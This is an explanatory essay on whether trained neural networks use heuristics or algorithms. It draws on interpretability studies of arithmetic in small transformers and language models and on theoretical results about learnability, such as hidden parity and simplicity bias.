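People who examine trained networks often describe what they find as either heuristics or an algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes models as comparing quantities with heuristics about the numbers and the units. For example, if the question is whether 900 grams or 2 kilograms is heavier, the larger number favors 900 grams and the larger unit favors 2 kilograms. Neither cue is reliable alone.

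These two cues give the correct rule when added in the right proportions. A weight is a number multiplied by a unit, so its logarithm is the logarithm of the number plus the logarithm of the unit. In base 10, with the gram as the basic unit, 900 grams gives about 2.95 + 0 and 2 kilograms gives about 0.30 + 3, so 2 kilograms is heavier. In other proportions, the cues give only a rough guide. We therefore can't tell from a list of a model's heuristics whether their combination is exact.

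In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) draws a related distinction between two styles of computation. A content-specific step maps particular inputs directly to particular outputs, as when a network learns to label some pictures "train" and others "cherry". What the network learns about labelling trains is of little use for labelling cherries, and learning a new label can make it worse at applying the old ones. A non-content-specific step applies a common principle to all its inputs.

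Shea thinks that basic deep networks compute in the content-specific style, and that networks with a separate memory store can use both styles, as people do. In his view, content-specific steps need a lot of training but then work quickly, while searching through stored memories or possible futures is flexible but slow. His claim is about patterns of activity across many units, because at a lower level each unit multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the input. So a network could be a collection of narrow tools at one level of description and a general medium at another.

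### A network that adds on a circle

One of the clearest examples of an algorithm in a trained network comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network quickly got the training sums right but did poorly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

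Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network adds. A clock adds modulo 12: if the hour hand moves on by 9 hours and then by 5, it points to 2. The network does something similar on several circles at once. For a whole number k, it represents the number a as an angle of k·a/113 of a full turn, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It finds the cosine for a + b with the formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

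and the sine with a matching formula. Each possible answer c then receives a score, the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is nearly a full turn. For k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99. The network adds the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which clearly separates the correct answer from the others. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did no better than guessing when they removed these five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

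These interventions are strong evidence that this network runs this algorithm. The algorithm works only for numbers from 0 to 112, so it is not a procedure for numbers of any length. Earlier in training, the same network relied on memorised sums. Nanda and colleagues found that the general mechanism grew gradually while the network still failed on unseen sums, and that the memorised sums faded later. Early on, it would have been roughly correct to describe the network as a table of answers, but wrong to expect it to remain one after further training.

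Another network may learn the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. One-layer networks without attention used every available frequency (which would be 56 for a modulus of 113), while one-layer transformers used far fewer. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric formulas in a network of a different design, one that generates images.

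Multiplication modulo a prime seemed messier. Earlier analyses of networks that had learned it found all frequencies at once and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent mess came from the method of analysis. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 4 by 5, the fourth and fifth powers, one can add the exponents 4 and 5 to get 9, subtract 6 because the powers repeat every six steps, and look up the third power. The answer is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. When the researchers analysed the network in terms of these exponents, they found a few clear frequencies and saw that it multiplied by adding exponents on a circle.

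### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their methods are harder to establish. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short problems, such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number fitted into a single token. To find which components mattered, they replaced a component's activity on one problem with its activity on another and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve. About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of that layer's units, were enough for high performance.

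Many of these units responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to certain remainders or to problems in which both numbers were the same. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation into types like these. When they switched off one type at a time, accuracy on problems that fitted its pattern fell by 29% on average, from an initial 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Switching off several types that fitted the same problem reduced accuracy much more. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a store of memorised sums.

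Rough patterns can pick out a single number when combined. Suppose one unit raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those of numbers that end in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158 fits all three patterns. In a real model, each unit is unreliable and raises the scores only a little, so a wrong number sometimes scores highest. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching heuristic units on average than those it got right, but the units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

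This account leaves part of the calculation unexplained. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs some information about the result. Roughly comparing the two numbers' sizes may be enough to find a range, but finding the last digit takes more computation.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose an answer that at first looks like the opposite theory. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The models represent a number by its position along a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, a shape Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. The models add by moving around the circles. For 37 + 25, the position on the circle of ten moves 7/10 of a turn and then another 5/10, ending at 2/10, which gives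 a last digit of 2. The position on the circle of a hundred ends at 62/100.

In GPT-J, the helix for the sum forms mostly in layers 14 to 18, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced some of the model's activity with a reconstruction based on this helix. At some layers, this nine-parameter description worked better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions. But they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and they say this algorithm may be only one of several methods the models use together.

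The two studies may be describing some of the same units. A unit whose activity peaks at every tenth value of a + b responds to a particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the unit reads one of the circles. Similarly, the position along the line could support heuristics about ranges. If so, whether the models use heuristics or an algorithm depends partly on whether one describes the units separately or together. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* likewise acknowledges that its account does not uniquely identify the mechanism behind the answers.

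Neither study supports a claim about long numbers, because both used numbers that each fit into one token. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same units when a problem appears in symbols, in Python code and in words. In three Llama-3 models, they found a compact set of units that the models used in all three formats, and these units mostly belonged to the same types of heuristic in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of the shared units from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the mistakes, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit rather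 than from separate circuits for each format.

Part of this improvement may have been copying, because the activity came from a run in which the model was already forming the answer. Still, the experiment gives some support to one explanation for Hassabis's "jagged intelligences", that a model can contain the machinery to solve a problem but fail because the wording doesn't activate it properly.

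### Sound and faulty mechanisms in the same model

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights that make mistakes when balancing parentheses. Many components in these models independently favour one next symbol or another. Some are right across a wide range of inputs and others are unreliable, and a model makes a mistake when the unreliable ones have more influence on the output. A method that gives the reliable components more influence raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability. Those models already had a mechanism for the task, even though a score of 0% would have looked like good evidence that they didn't.

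Behaviour alone sometimes gives evidence that one model uses several methods. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on shift ciphers, which move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, for example, CAT becomes FDW. The most common shift on the internet is 13, because forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. It also takes the most steps to decode if one can go either way round the alphabet, since a shift of 25 can be undone by moving one step forward. Shift ciphers therefore let researchers separate the effect of a task's familiarity from the effect of the number of steps it takes.

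The models were prompted to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. A model that had only memorised common ciphers should do well at a shift of 13 and badly at most others. A model that followed a procedure perfectly would score 100% at every shift. If it sometimes made mistakes, its accuracy should fall as the shift approaches 13 and then recover. For example, if each step succeeds 99% of the time, decoding a word with a shift of 1 takes seven steps and succeeds 93% of the time, while a shift of 12 takes 84 steps and succeeds 43% of the time.

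GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift increased to 12, spiked at 13, and recovered at the highest shifts. Accuracy also depended on how probable the correct output was, ranging from 26% for nonsense strings like "xcbrouw" to 70% for ordinary words. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combines memorisation, a preference for probable words and a noisy form of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on a version of the task that used numbers instead of letters, so a general inability to shift by a fixed amount does not explain its mistakes with letters.

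Applying a small rule, such as "b comes after a", as many times as the cipher requires is a procedure, even if it is an unreliable one. A sceptic who says that GPT-4 has merely learned such rules, and can chain a limited number of them, may therefore disagree with Prabhakar and colleagues only about what to call it. Nobody looked inside GPT-4 in this study, so it supports a claim about the pattern of mistakes more strongly than one about the circuits that produce it.

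Models can also differ from one another on the same problem. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model (2025)* examined the reasoning that several models wrote out while working out who did what in sentences with many nested clauses. On one sentence with an implausible meaning, Gemini refused to answer, DeepSeek answered correctly after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning, and Claude worked through the structure and answered correctly in 601 tokens. However, written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model. In the cipher study, GPT-4 sometimes wrote one sequence of letters and then gave a more familiar word as its final answer.

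### The heuristics hypothesis

Results like these have inspired the heuristics hypothesis in online discussions of AI. According to this hypothesis, neural networks contain only combined heuristics, and these are enough for any ability. A heuristic here is a small, understandable function that the network learned from its training data, such as a look-up or simple arithmetic. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use the outputs of earlier ones.

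These heuristics can feed into one another, like logic gates in a circuit. A NAND gate is a small, understandable function, so it would count as a heuristic, and NAND gates can be combined to compute any Boolean function. A network that had learned the school method of addition would fit the hypothesis, and so would one that stored a huge table of sums. Critics therefore object that the hypothesis doesn't rule anything out. Supporters answer that it predicts people will be able to understand a network by breaking it down into heuristics. But the hypothesis doesn't imply this, because a computer made of billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is simple.

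The hypothesis would be easier to test if it were more specific. For example, researchers could predict that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others, or that no chain of heuristics has more than a few steps. Nikankin and colleagues make a fairly specific claim that an unordered combination of heuristics explains most of the models' accuracy in arithmetic. Evidence that arithmetic depends on units working in a particular order would count against this claim, but would be easy to reconcile with the broader hypothesis.

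Another objection is that models also plan, search and run cleaner algorithms. The network that adds on a circle runs one such algorithm. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) provides evidence of planning. It trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems, then trained probes (simple classifiers) to detect from a model's internal activity whether a quantity was ready to calculate next and whether the answer required it. Most wrong solutions went wrong at a quantity that the internal activity had incorrectly marked as ready or necessary. The probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model had written its first step. This suggests that the models had already worked out something about which quantities to calculate, rather than simply choosing each sentence as they wrote it.

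A supporter of the hypothesis can accept this and say that planning itself consists of heuristics, just as the XOR circuit consists of NAND gates. That is reasonable, but the supporter has then conceded that heuristics can form an orderly procedure, so the claim that a network is "just heuristics" is no longer a reason to expect it to fail at anything.

The published evidence probably also exaggerates the share of simple heuristics. A unit that responds to even numbers is much easier to recognise than an algorithm spread over thousands of units, so researchers would report more heuristics than algorithms even if models contained plenty of both.

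### What other weights could represent

Each of these studies examined particular trained models. Nikankin and colleagues found evidence that Llama3-8B, with its trained weights, relies on many simple units for arithmetic with small numbers. This does not show that a transformer of this design can do arithmetic only by such means, because that claim covers every possible setting of its 8 billion weights. Even if each weight could have only two values, there would be about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion settings, and examining one of them cannot rule out that another carries out a general procedure.

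Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, give an example of the gap. They built a transformer by hand that solves an algorithmic task in a simple way and generalises well. They also designed a training objective that rewards simple solutions, and confirmed that the handmade solution does well on it. But standard training methods, starting from random weights, failed to find such a solution. Someone studying only the trained networks could easily have concluded that the architecture could not represent one.

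Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to both training and architecture. Their evidence gives some support to the claim about training. They followed the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that training gradually strengthened them instead of replacing them. At each stage they checked, the heuristics that survived to the end accounted on average for 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. But this is weak evidence against the architecture, because a different training run might have led the same architecture to a different method.

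## Whether training can find what a network can represent

Theorems about what networks can represent do not establish whether a different training run would lead the same architecture to a better method, because that is a question about learning. Many methods can represent any computable function or approximate any continuous one, but some of them are hopeless for learning.

In an online discussion of routes to AGI, one commenter described an easy-to-program method that draws Turing machines at random, tests each one on the data, and keeps the best fit so far. If the time limit for each test keeps growing, the method will eventually find a machine that fits the data from any computable process. But if the shortest suitable program has 1,000 bits, a random string of that length matches it about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. The commenter concluded that Turing completeness is the wrong test of whether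 a method could lead to AGI.

Random forests are a more practical example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, such as whether x is greater than 0.3, and gives the same output for all inputs that reach the same end point. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a random part of the data. With enough tests, a forest can divide a bounded region finely enough to approximate any continuous function on it, so it is a universal approximator too. But a forest trained on x² between 0 and 1 will output about 1 at x = 10, instead of 100, because x = 10 reaches the same end points as x = 1.

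In a debate about whether language models could reach AGI just by getting larger, a sceptic asked what would happen if someone trained an enormous random forest on GPT-3's data. The sceptic expected the output to be impressive and to improve with more data, but thought few people would expect AGI from it. The sceptic suggested that a language model might likewise be a huge ensemble of simple heuristics that produces human-like text without the reasoning behind it.

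The sceptic's opponent replied that a big enough forest might well lead to AGI, and saw no reason why a massive ensemble of heuristics couldn't be intelligent. Text contains logic and hypothesis testing, which a system may have to reproduce to predict text very well. Even with the word order scrambled, a model that sees "= 32 44 +" has to add and subtract to know that 76, 12 and −12 are the likely missing numbers. The opponent still thought forests less promising than networks, because people would probably have noticed and switched to forests if they generalised better. The two therefore disagreed about how well each method generalises, and neither relied on universality.

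### Fitting the data and going beyond them

Even fitting the training examples can be hard. In the late 1980s, Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given architecture has weights that fit a given set of examples. Proposed weights are easy to check, but a fast method that always found weights that fit, when they exist, would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that the problem is NP-complete even for a network of three threshold units, two of which feed into the third.

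These results concern the worst possible examples and a fixed architecture. If a network has as many hidden units as there are examples, it is easy to calculate weights that fit them all, because the network can deal with each example separately. Today's large networks can memorise even random labels. It is harder to get the right answers for inputs outside the training data.

No learner can predict the answers for unseen inputs better than all others on every problem. Suppose a function takes three bits, so it has eight possible inputs, and a learner has seen the answers for six of them. Each of the other two answers could be 0 or 1, which leaves four possible functions. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both answers right for one of these functions, one right for two of them, and neither right for the last. On average it gets one of the two right, the same as guessing. David Wolpert's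 "no free lunch" theorems extend this to learning in general, showing that every learner does equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible functions.

The average includes a vast number of functions nobody would want to learn. A function of 20 bits has a table of about a million answers, and almost all such tables have no pattern. Fewer than one in 10 to the power of 150,000 has a program even half as long as the table. A learner that does well only on functions with short programs therefore loses very little, provided the problems people care about have short programs. The theorems show that a learner needs an inductive bias, but they don't rule out a single bias that suits nearly all real problems.

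Some functions with short programs are still unlearnable. A cipher with a 256-bit secret key is a short calculation, so a network of moderate size can represent it. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient procedure can learn from examples to predict its output for new inputs, since an attacker could use that procedure to break it. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) points out that no efficient learner can always match the best network of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). This limit applies to every learner, including people, so an essentialist can't use it as an argument against neural networks in particular.

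### An unknown ten of a hundred bits

A fairer test is a problem that some other method learns easily. Suppose somebody secretly chooses 10 positions in a string of 100 bits. A string's label is 1 if an odd number of the chosen positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones.

A small network can represent any of these parity functions. Ten threshold units count the 1s in the chosen positions. The first unit is active if there is at least one 1, the second if there are at least two, and so on. An output unit adds their outputs with alternating signs. With three 1s, for example, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

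There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose 10 positions from 100. An ideal example would rule out half of the remaining candidates, so 44 ideal examples could identify the right one, since 2⁴⁴ is about 17.6 trillion. Random examples are nearly as good. Any two candidates agree on exactly half of all strings, so each random example has an even chance of ruling out any particular wrong candidate. After 54 random examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is about 0.001.

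A computer that tested a billion candidates per second would check them all in about five hours, but it would need about 50 billion years for 20 positions out of 200. Row reduction, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, avoids this search. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is among the chosen ones and 0 otherwise. Each example gives one equation. With three positions, the string 110 with label 1 means s₁ + s₂ is odd, and 111 with label 0 means s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. Together they imply s₃ = 1. If 011 has label 1, s₂ + s₃ is odd, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. For 100 positions, about 110 random examples are almost always enough.

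Gradient descent, the usual training method, shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the average error. It struggles with this problem because finding only some of the positions that determine the parity does not reduce the error. A network that had found nine of the ten positions and ignored the last would be right exactly half the time, the same as random guessing.

Correlation gives an estimate of how weak the signal is. Two functions have correlation 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time, and −1 if they never agree. For any function the network might compute, the squares of its correlations with all the parity functions add up to 1. Its squared correlation with the target, averaged over the 17.3 trillion candidates, is therefore at most 1 in 17.3 trillion, so a typical correlation is about 1 in 4 million or less. Random variation between examples would hide a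 correlation this small unless training averaged over trillions of examples. With only two chosen positions, there are 4,950 candidates and a typical correlation is about 1 in 70, which thousands of examples can reveal.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove a general version of this in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They show that gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs, with a little random noise in each update, can efficiently learn the parity of k randomly chosen bits only if k stays fixed as the strings get longer. Decision trees grown one question at a time have a similar problem, because no question about a single bit predicts the label better than chance.

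### A network with another learner inside it

But Abbe and Sandon also prove that suitably constructed networks can learn parity, along with everything else that any efficient method can learn from examples. Their proof uses a version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that updates the weights after each example instead of averaging over all of them.

Suppose some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples. Abbe and Sandon show that one can then construct, also in polynomial time, a network and starting weights from which SGD learns the same class with practically the same accuracy. The starting weights do not depend on which function in the class is the target. For parity, an engineer could build the network and set its starting weights before anyone chose the ten positions, so the untrained network does not encode those positions.

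The network does contain the other learning algorithm. Its main part is a circuit that reads the current example and the contents of a memory, then computes what the memory should contain next. The units in this circuit always operate where their activation function is flat, so a small change in a weight would not affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and training does not change the circuit's weights.

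The memory consists of other weights, each storing one bit in its sign. The circuit controls which of these weights an output error can affect. If it blocks the path to a weight, that weight stays the same. If it opens the path and the network then gives a wrong answer, the update multiplies the weight by −1, which flips the bit. To learn parity, the circuit could carry out row reduction while SGD stored the equations.

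Averaging over all the inputs makes this scheme fail because it mixes information from different examples. Abbe and Sandon prove that noisy gradient descent on the full average fails to learn the parity of n-bit strings when n is large enough, even with nearly 2^(n/10) steps and whatever the starting weights.

Two anonymous reviewers of the conference version, *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), questioned how much the positive result shows. One thought the paper misused the term "universal learning", since the network seemed to depend on the algorithm it imitates. The other doubted that a result about such a complex network has any bearing on the networks people use. Abbe and Sandon partly answer the first objection by noting that the circuit could instead run a general procedure that learns anything learnable within a certain limit on time and examples, so a single network would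 work for all those tasks. But as Goel and colleagues observe, someone would still have to build this procedure into the network.

The theorem therefore gives very little reason to expect ordinary training to succeed. Engineers usually start from random weights and rely on SGD to find a method, whereas the theorem's construction uses SGD to write data into the memory of a program that already exists. A person has to write the program that performs the task in Bates's compiled networks, and the program that learns the task in Abbe and Sandon's.

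The theorem rules out a general essentialist proof that no neural network trained with SGD can learn something that another efficient method learns from examples. Proving such a limit would require an extra assumption about the starting weights, the architecture, the noise or the way training averages its examples. Abbe and Sandon conjecture, but have not proved, that random starting weights are enough to prevent learning when the target has almost no correlation with the functions that random networks compute.

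### Algorithms from luck and from data

Goel and colleagues wanted a network that could discover a learning algorithm that was not built in. Their network reuses one small set of weights at every position in a layer and across successive layers, much as a Turing machine uses one table of instructions at every cell and step. The network may therefore have trillions of units but only a few weights to find. The training procedure draws these weights at random, uses SGD to store the examples in the first layer, tests the result on other examples, and starts again with a new draw. Some draw will eventually do as well as any efficient learning program of a given size, including row reduction.

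This means nobody has to build in the algorithm, but it brings back the search through random Turing machines. For a program with s states, the theorem guarantees only that each attempt succeeds with probability at least s^(−cs²), where c is some constant. If c were 1, a ten-state program would be guaranteed only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance per attempt. The method still counts as efficient in theory because the bound on the number of attempts does not grow with the amount of data. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are much too large to be practical. Gradient descent does not help find the program, because they set the learning rate for the repeated weights to zero.

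Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, takes the algorithm from the training data instead. The predictors in the paper's theorem are linear, meaning that they score each possible next symbol with a weighted sum of the symbols so far and choose the one with the highest score. A linear predictor cannot compute the XOR of two bits a and b in one step, but it can if it first writes an intermediate symbol c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. If both bits are 1, c is 1 and the total is 0, so it writes 0. If only a is 1, c is 0 and the total is 1, so it writes 1.

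The parity of ten chosen bits takes 18 symbols in this way, two for each bit after the first. If the training data include these symbols, the learner can solve 18 separate linear problems, each with a simple method, instead of having to find all ten positions at once. Malach proves that a linear predictor can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, given a suitable data set of this kind. The predictor may use different weights at each position, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will work on sequences longer than those in its training data.

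In one of Malach's experiments, a network with 775 million weights and no attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that included written steps. It did about as well as a transformer with 7 billion weights that other researchers had trained for arithmetic. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from learning to predict one token after another rather than from their architecture.

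| Result | Source of the algorithm | What SGD does | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and Sandon | the starting weights | writes bits into a memory | somebody must build in a learner |
| Goel and colleagues | random draws | stores the examples | far too many attempts |
| Malach | worked steps in the data | learns each step | somebody must supply the steps |

Malach's theorem is the closest of these to how people train language models, which learn from a great deal of text with worked solutions. It suggests that the architecture matters less than essentialists often suppose and that the content of the data matters more. Parity is much harder to learn from answers alone than from worked solutions. But people have written down few of the steps by which they recognise a promising research idea, for example, so a model may have to find useful steps for itself. Reinforcement learning tries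 to make it do so.

Goel and colleagues mention that a network might also acquire a learner through earlier training. In experiments from 2022, transformers learned to carry out simple learning algorithms on examples in their input. Their earlier training had produced the learner that Abbe and Sandon would have had to build by hand.

### Deep learning as a search for simple programs

In 2026 Zach Furman proposed a more ambitious hypothesis about ordinary training, arguing that deep learning works because it performs something like a search through programs, favouring simple ones. He did not claim the idea was new, but said it had become hard to avoid and that somebody should try to make it precise.

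The model for such a search is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s. It weights every program that fits the data, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. For example, correct addition and a rule that ignores carries after 20 digits both fit all sums of up to 20 digits. If the exception adds 20 bits to the program, the correct rule gets about a million times as much weight.

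No procedure can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because it would have to solve the halting problem. Furman suggests that gradient descent approximates it by building up a program gradually instead of testing complete programs one after another. That would explain how gradient descent could succeed where a random search for Turing machines is hopeless.

A critic in the comments at first read Furman as saying only that programs can be seen as "fancy curves". Furman replied that programs are trivially functions, but that it is far from trivial for a method of fitting functions to find simple programs. Fitting a polynomial does not do this. He also counts decision trees among the narrow methods, although large forests are universal approximators. It would be more accurate to say that some functions with short programs need enormous trees. A tree for the parity of ten bits needs 1,024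 leaves even if one knows which bits matter, whereas a network needs only eleven units.

Part of Furman's evidence comes from inside trained networks. In image recognition networks, units that detect edges feed into units that detect shapes, which feed into units that detect objects. He also cites the small transformer that adds on a circle, a method much more compact than a table of sums.

He also appeals to work on how many units a network needs to approximate a function. Suppose a function has eight inputs, and an approximation divides the range of each input into ten parts. The approximation must then cover 10⁸ combinations. But if the function combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and does so once more, it consists of seven functions of two inputs, each with 100 combinations, for a total of 700. A deep network can follow this structure layer by layer. This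 explains why networks can be small when a task has reusable parts, but not how training finds those parts.

Furman's third puzzle is that the same network can memorise random labels and yet generalise well when the labels are real. The network could memorise the real data too, so something about training must favour solutions that generalise. A bias towards simple programs would explain this, but so would a weaker bias towards functions that change smoothly from one input to the next.

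After Furman's reply, the critic asked what else people thought neural networks were doing, and proposed a more modest version of the idea, in which training finds a fairly simple solution but not the simplest. Like an organism, a trained network would be modular in many ways but also full of odd dependencies between its parts. Researchers have found a mixture of sound and faulty mechanisms in language models, which fits this version better than it fits a close approximation to Solomonoff induction.

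Whether an ability generalises can depend on a small difference in simplicity between two programs. The carry shortcut described earlier is also a short program, and a learner that settles for it will not add long numbers reliably.

The sceptic who asked about random forests also argued that a network's architecture affects which solutions it learns easily. Convolutional networks apply the same weights to every part of an image. A wide enough network without this constraint could represent whatever a convolutional network learns, but in practice it learns something different. The sceptic also claimed that a plain network does not learn to copy its input to its output unless the training data practically force it to memorise the rule. Copying is about as simple as a program can be, so this would be hard to reconcile with a general preference for short programs.

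The opponent thought that training on text might force a model to develop the right representations, because it could not predict well enough without them. The sceptic replied that the purpose of such representations is to handle cases the data don't cover, so they would be of little use to a model that acquired them only after seeing examples of every kind of case.

Furman thinks his hypothesis is a reason to expect further gains from scale, since it gives no reason in principle for a hard ceiling. He adds that limits on efficiency or data could still restrict those gains. The inference also depends on how close the approximation is, and there is little evidence about that so far.

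### Small weights and short descriptions

Recent theorems make part of the connection precise. Musat's theorem, described earlier, relates the smallest total size of a looped transformer's weights to the length of the shortest program for the same function, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Engineers already favour small weights by using weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it.

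Musat proves that if training found the network that best balances fitting the data against keeping the weights small, that network would compress the data about as well as the program that best balances fit against length. This holds in the limit of very complex tasks, and only if the strength of the weight decay suits the task.

The theorem also leads to an upper bound on the error rate that does not depend on the network's total number of weights. Suppose the permitted weights are −1, 0 and 1, and a network with 50,000 nonzero weights fits all n training examples. With high probability, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is below roughly 50,000 × log₂ 50,000 / n, ignoring a term with an unspecified constant. With about 78 million examples, this bound falls below 1%, whether the network has a million weights in total or a trillion.

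Musat cites two similar results from 2025 for networks without loops. Jacot relates the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that approximates the same function. Mingard and colleagues relate the complexity of small two-layer networks to that of logical formulas.

These results concern the best possible weights, and Musat acknowledges that they leave out how training proceeds. Random starting weights don't create the preference for simplicity either, at least in this architecture. Musat shows that as looped networks with independently drawn weights get wider, either almost none have small total weights or almost none ever produce any output.

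Shaw and colleagues measure simplicity by the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have 1,000 random strings from the parity problem, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. Sending each label separately takes 1,000 bits. If she instead describes parity functions in general and uses 44 more bits to specify the ten positions, Bob can work out all the labels. The best model gives the shortest total message, including the description of the model and corrections for its errors.

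Shaw and colleagues proved that, under a suitable measure of the description length of a transformer's weights, the best transformer compresses any data set as well as the best program, to within a fixed number of bits, as its permitted time and memory grow. They also constructed a version of this measure that gradient descent can optimize. When they used that version as the training objective, a solution they built by hand did well, but standard training from random weights did not find it.

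With parity, for example, an objective that rewards short descriptions would rank the correct rule first, because with a few hundred examples the rule's description is far shorter than a list of the labels. But gradient descent gets almost no signal that it is approaching the rule, so the reward for a short description doesn't help it find the rule.

Furman's hypothesis therefore cannot hold for every simple program. It is more plausible for programs that training can build in stages, each of which improves the predictions. Addition is partly like this. A network that adds each column and ignores carries gets many digits right, and one that passes a carry across a single column gets more right. An essentialist who claims that further training will never add a mechanism M has to explain why M would be different. One possible reason is that M is useless until complete, as with the ten positions,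 and the training data contain no worked steps that lead to it.

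## What each view expects further training to add

Essentialists expect further training to sharpen the mechanisms a network already has, and perhaps to add more of the same kind. On this view, average scores may rise a lot, but a certain class of failures should remain. Defenders of completeness expect any ability to appear once the data contain enough information about it, the training objective rewards it, and the network is large enough.

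The network that adds with the carry shortcut fails when a carry has to pass through several columns. An essentialist will predict that after more training on random short sums, it will still get 99,999 + 1 wrong. A defender of completeness may well agree, because random sums seldom contain long carries, but will predict that the error disappears once the developers add enough sums that do. To test the two views, the developers could train the network on carries through up to ten columns and test it on carries through thirty. If it succeeded, training would have built the mechanism that the essentialist said it would never add. If it failed, it would probably have learned only more special cases, though the defender could still ask for more data.

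Real disputes are rarely this clear, and each side can fit most results to its view. When a model gains an ability, an essentialist can say that the mechanism was already there in a weak form, or that the developers changed the kind of training, since the essentialist premise covers only more of the same kind. When a model keeps failing, a defender of completeness can blame the data, the objective or the size of the network, and no training result can refute the claim that some setting of the weights would work.

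Essentialism would be harder to defend if an essentialist named in advance a mechanism they said a kind of training couldn't supply, researchers had good evidence that a model lacked it, and that training then supplied it. Someone who expects training to find every useful ability would struggle to explain a task that models failed to learn in larger and larger runs, despite plenty of data and a suitable reward, when some other method learned it easily. Hidden parity is close to such a task when models are trained on answers alone.

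### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning on base models (language models trained only to predict text) is a useful test because nobody shows the model a solution. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. Any ability the model ends up with must therefore have come from changes to its own attempts.

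This also limits what the training can reinforce. Researchers often collect eight attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that any of the eight succeeds is 0.8%.

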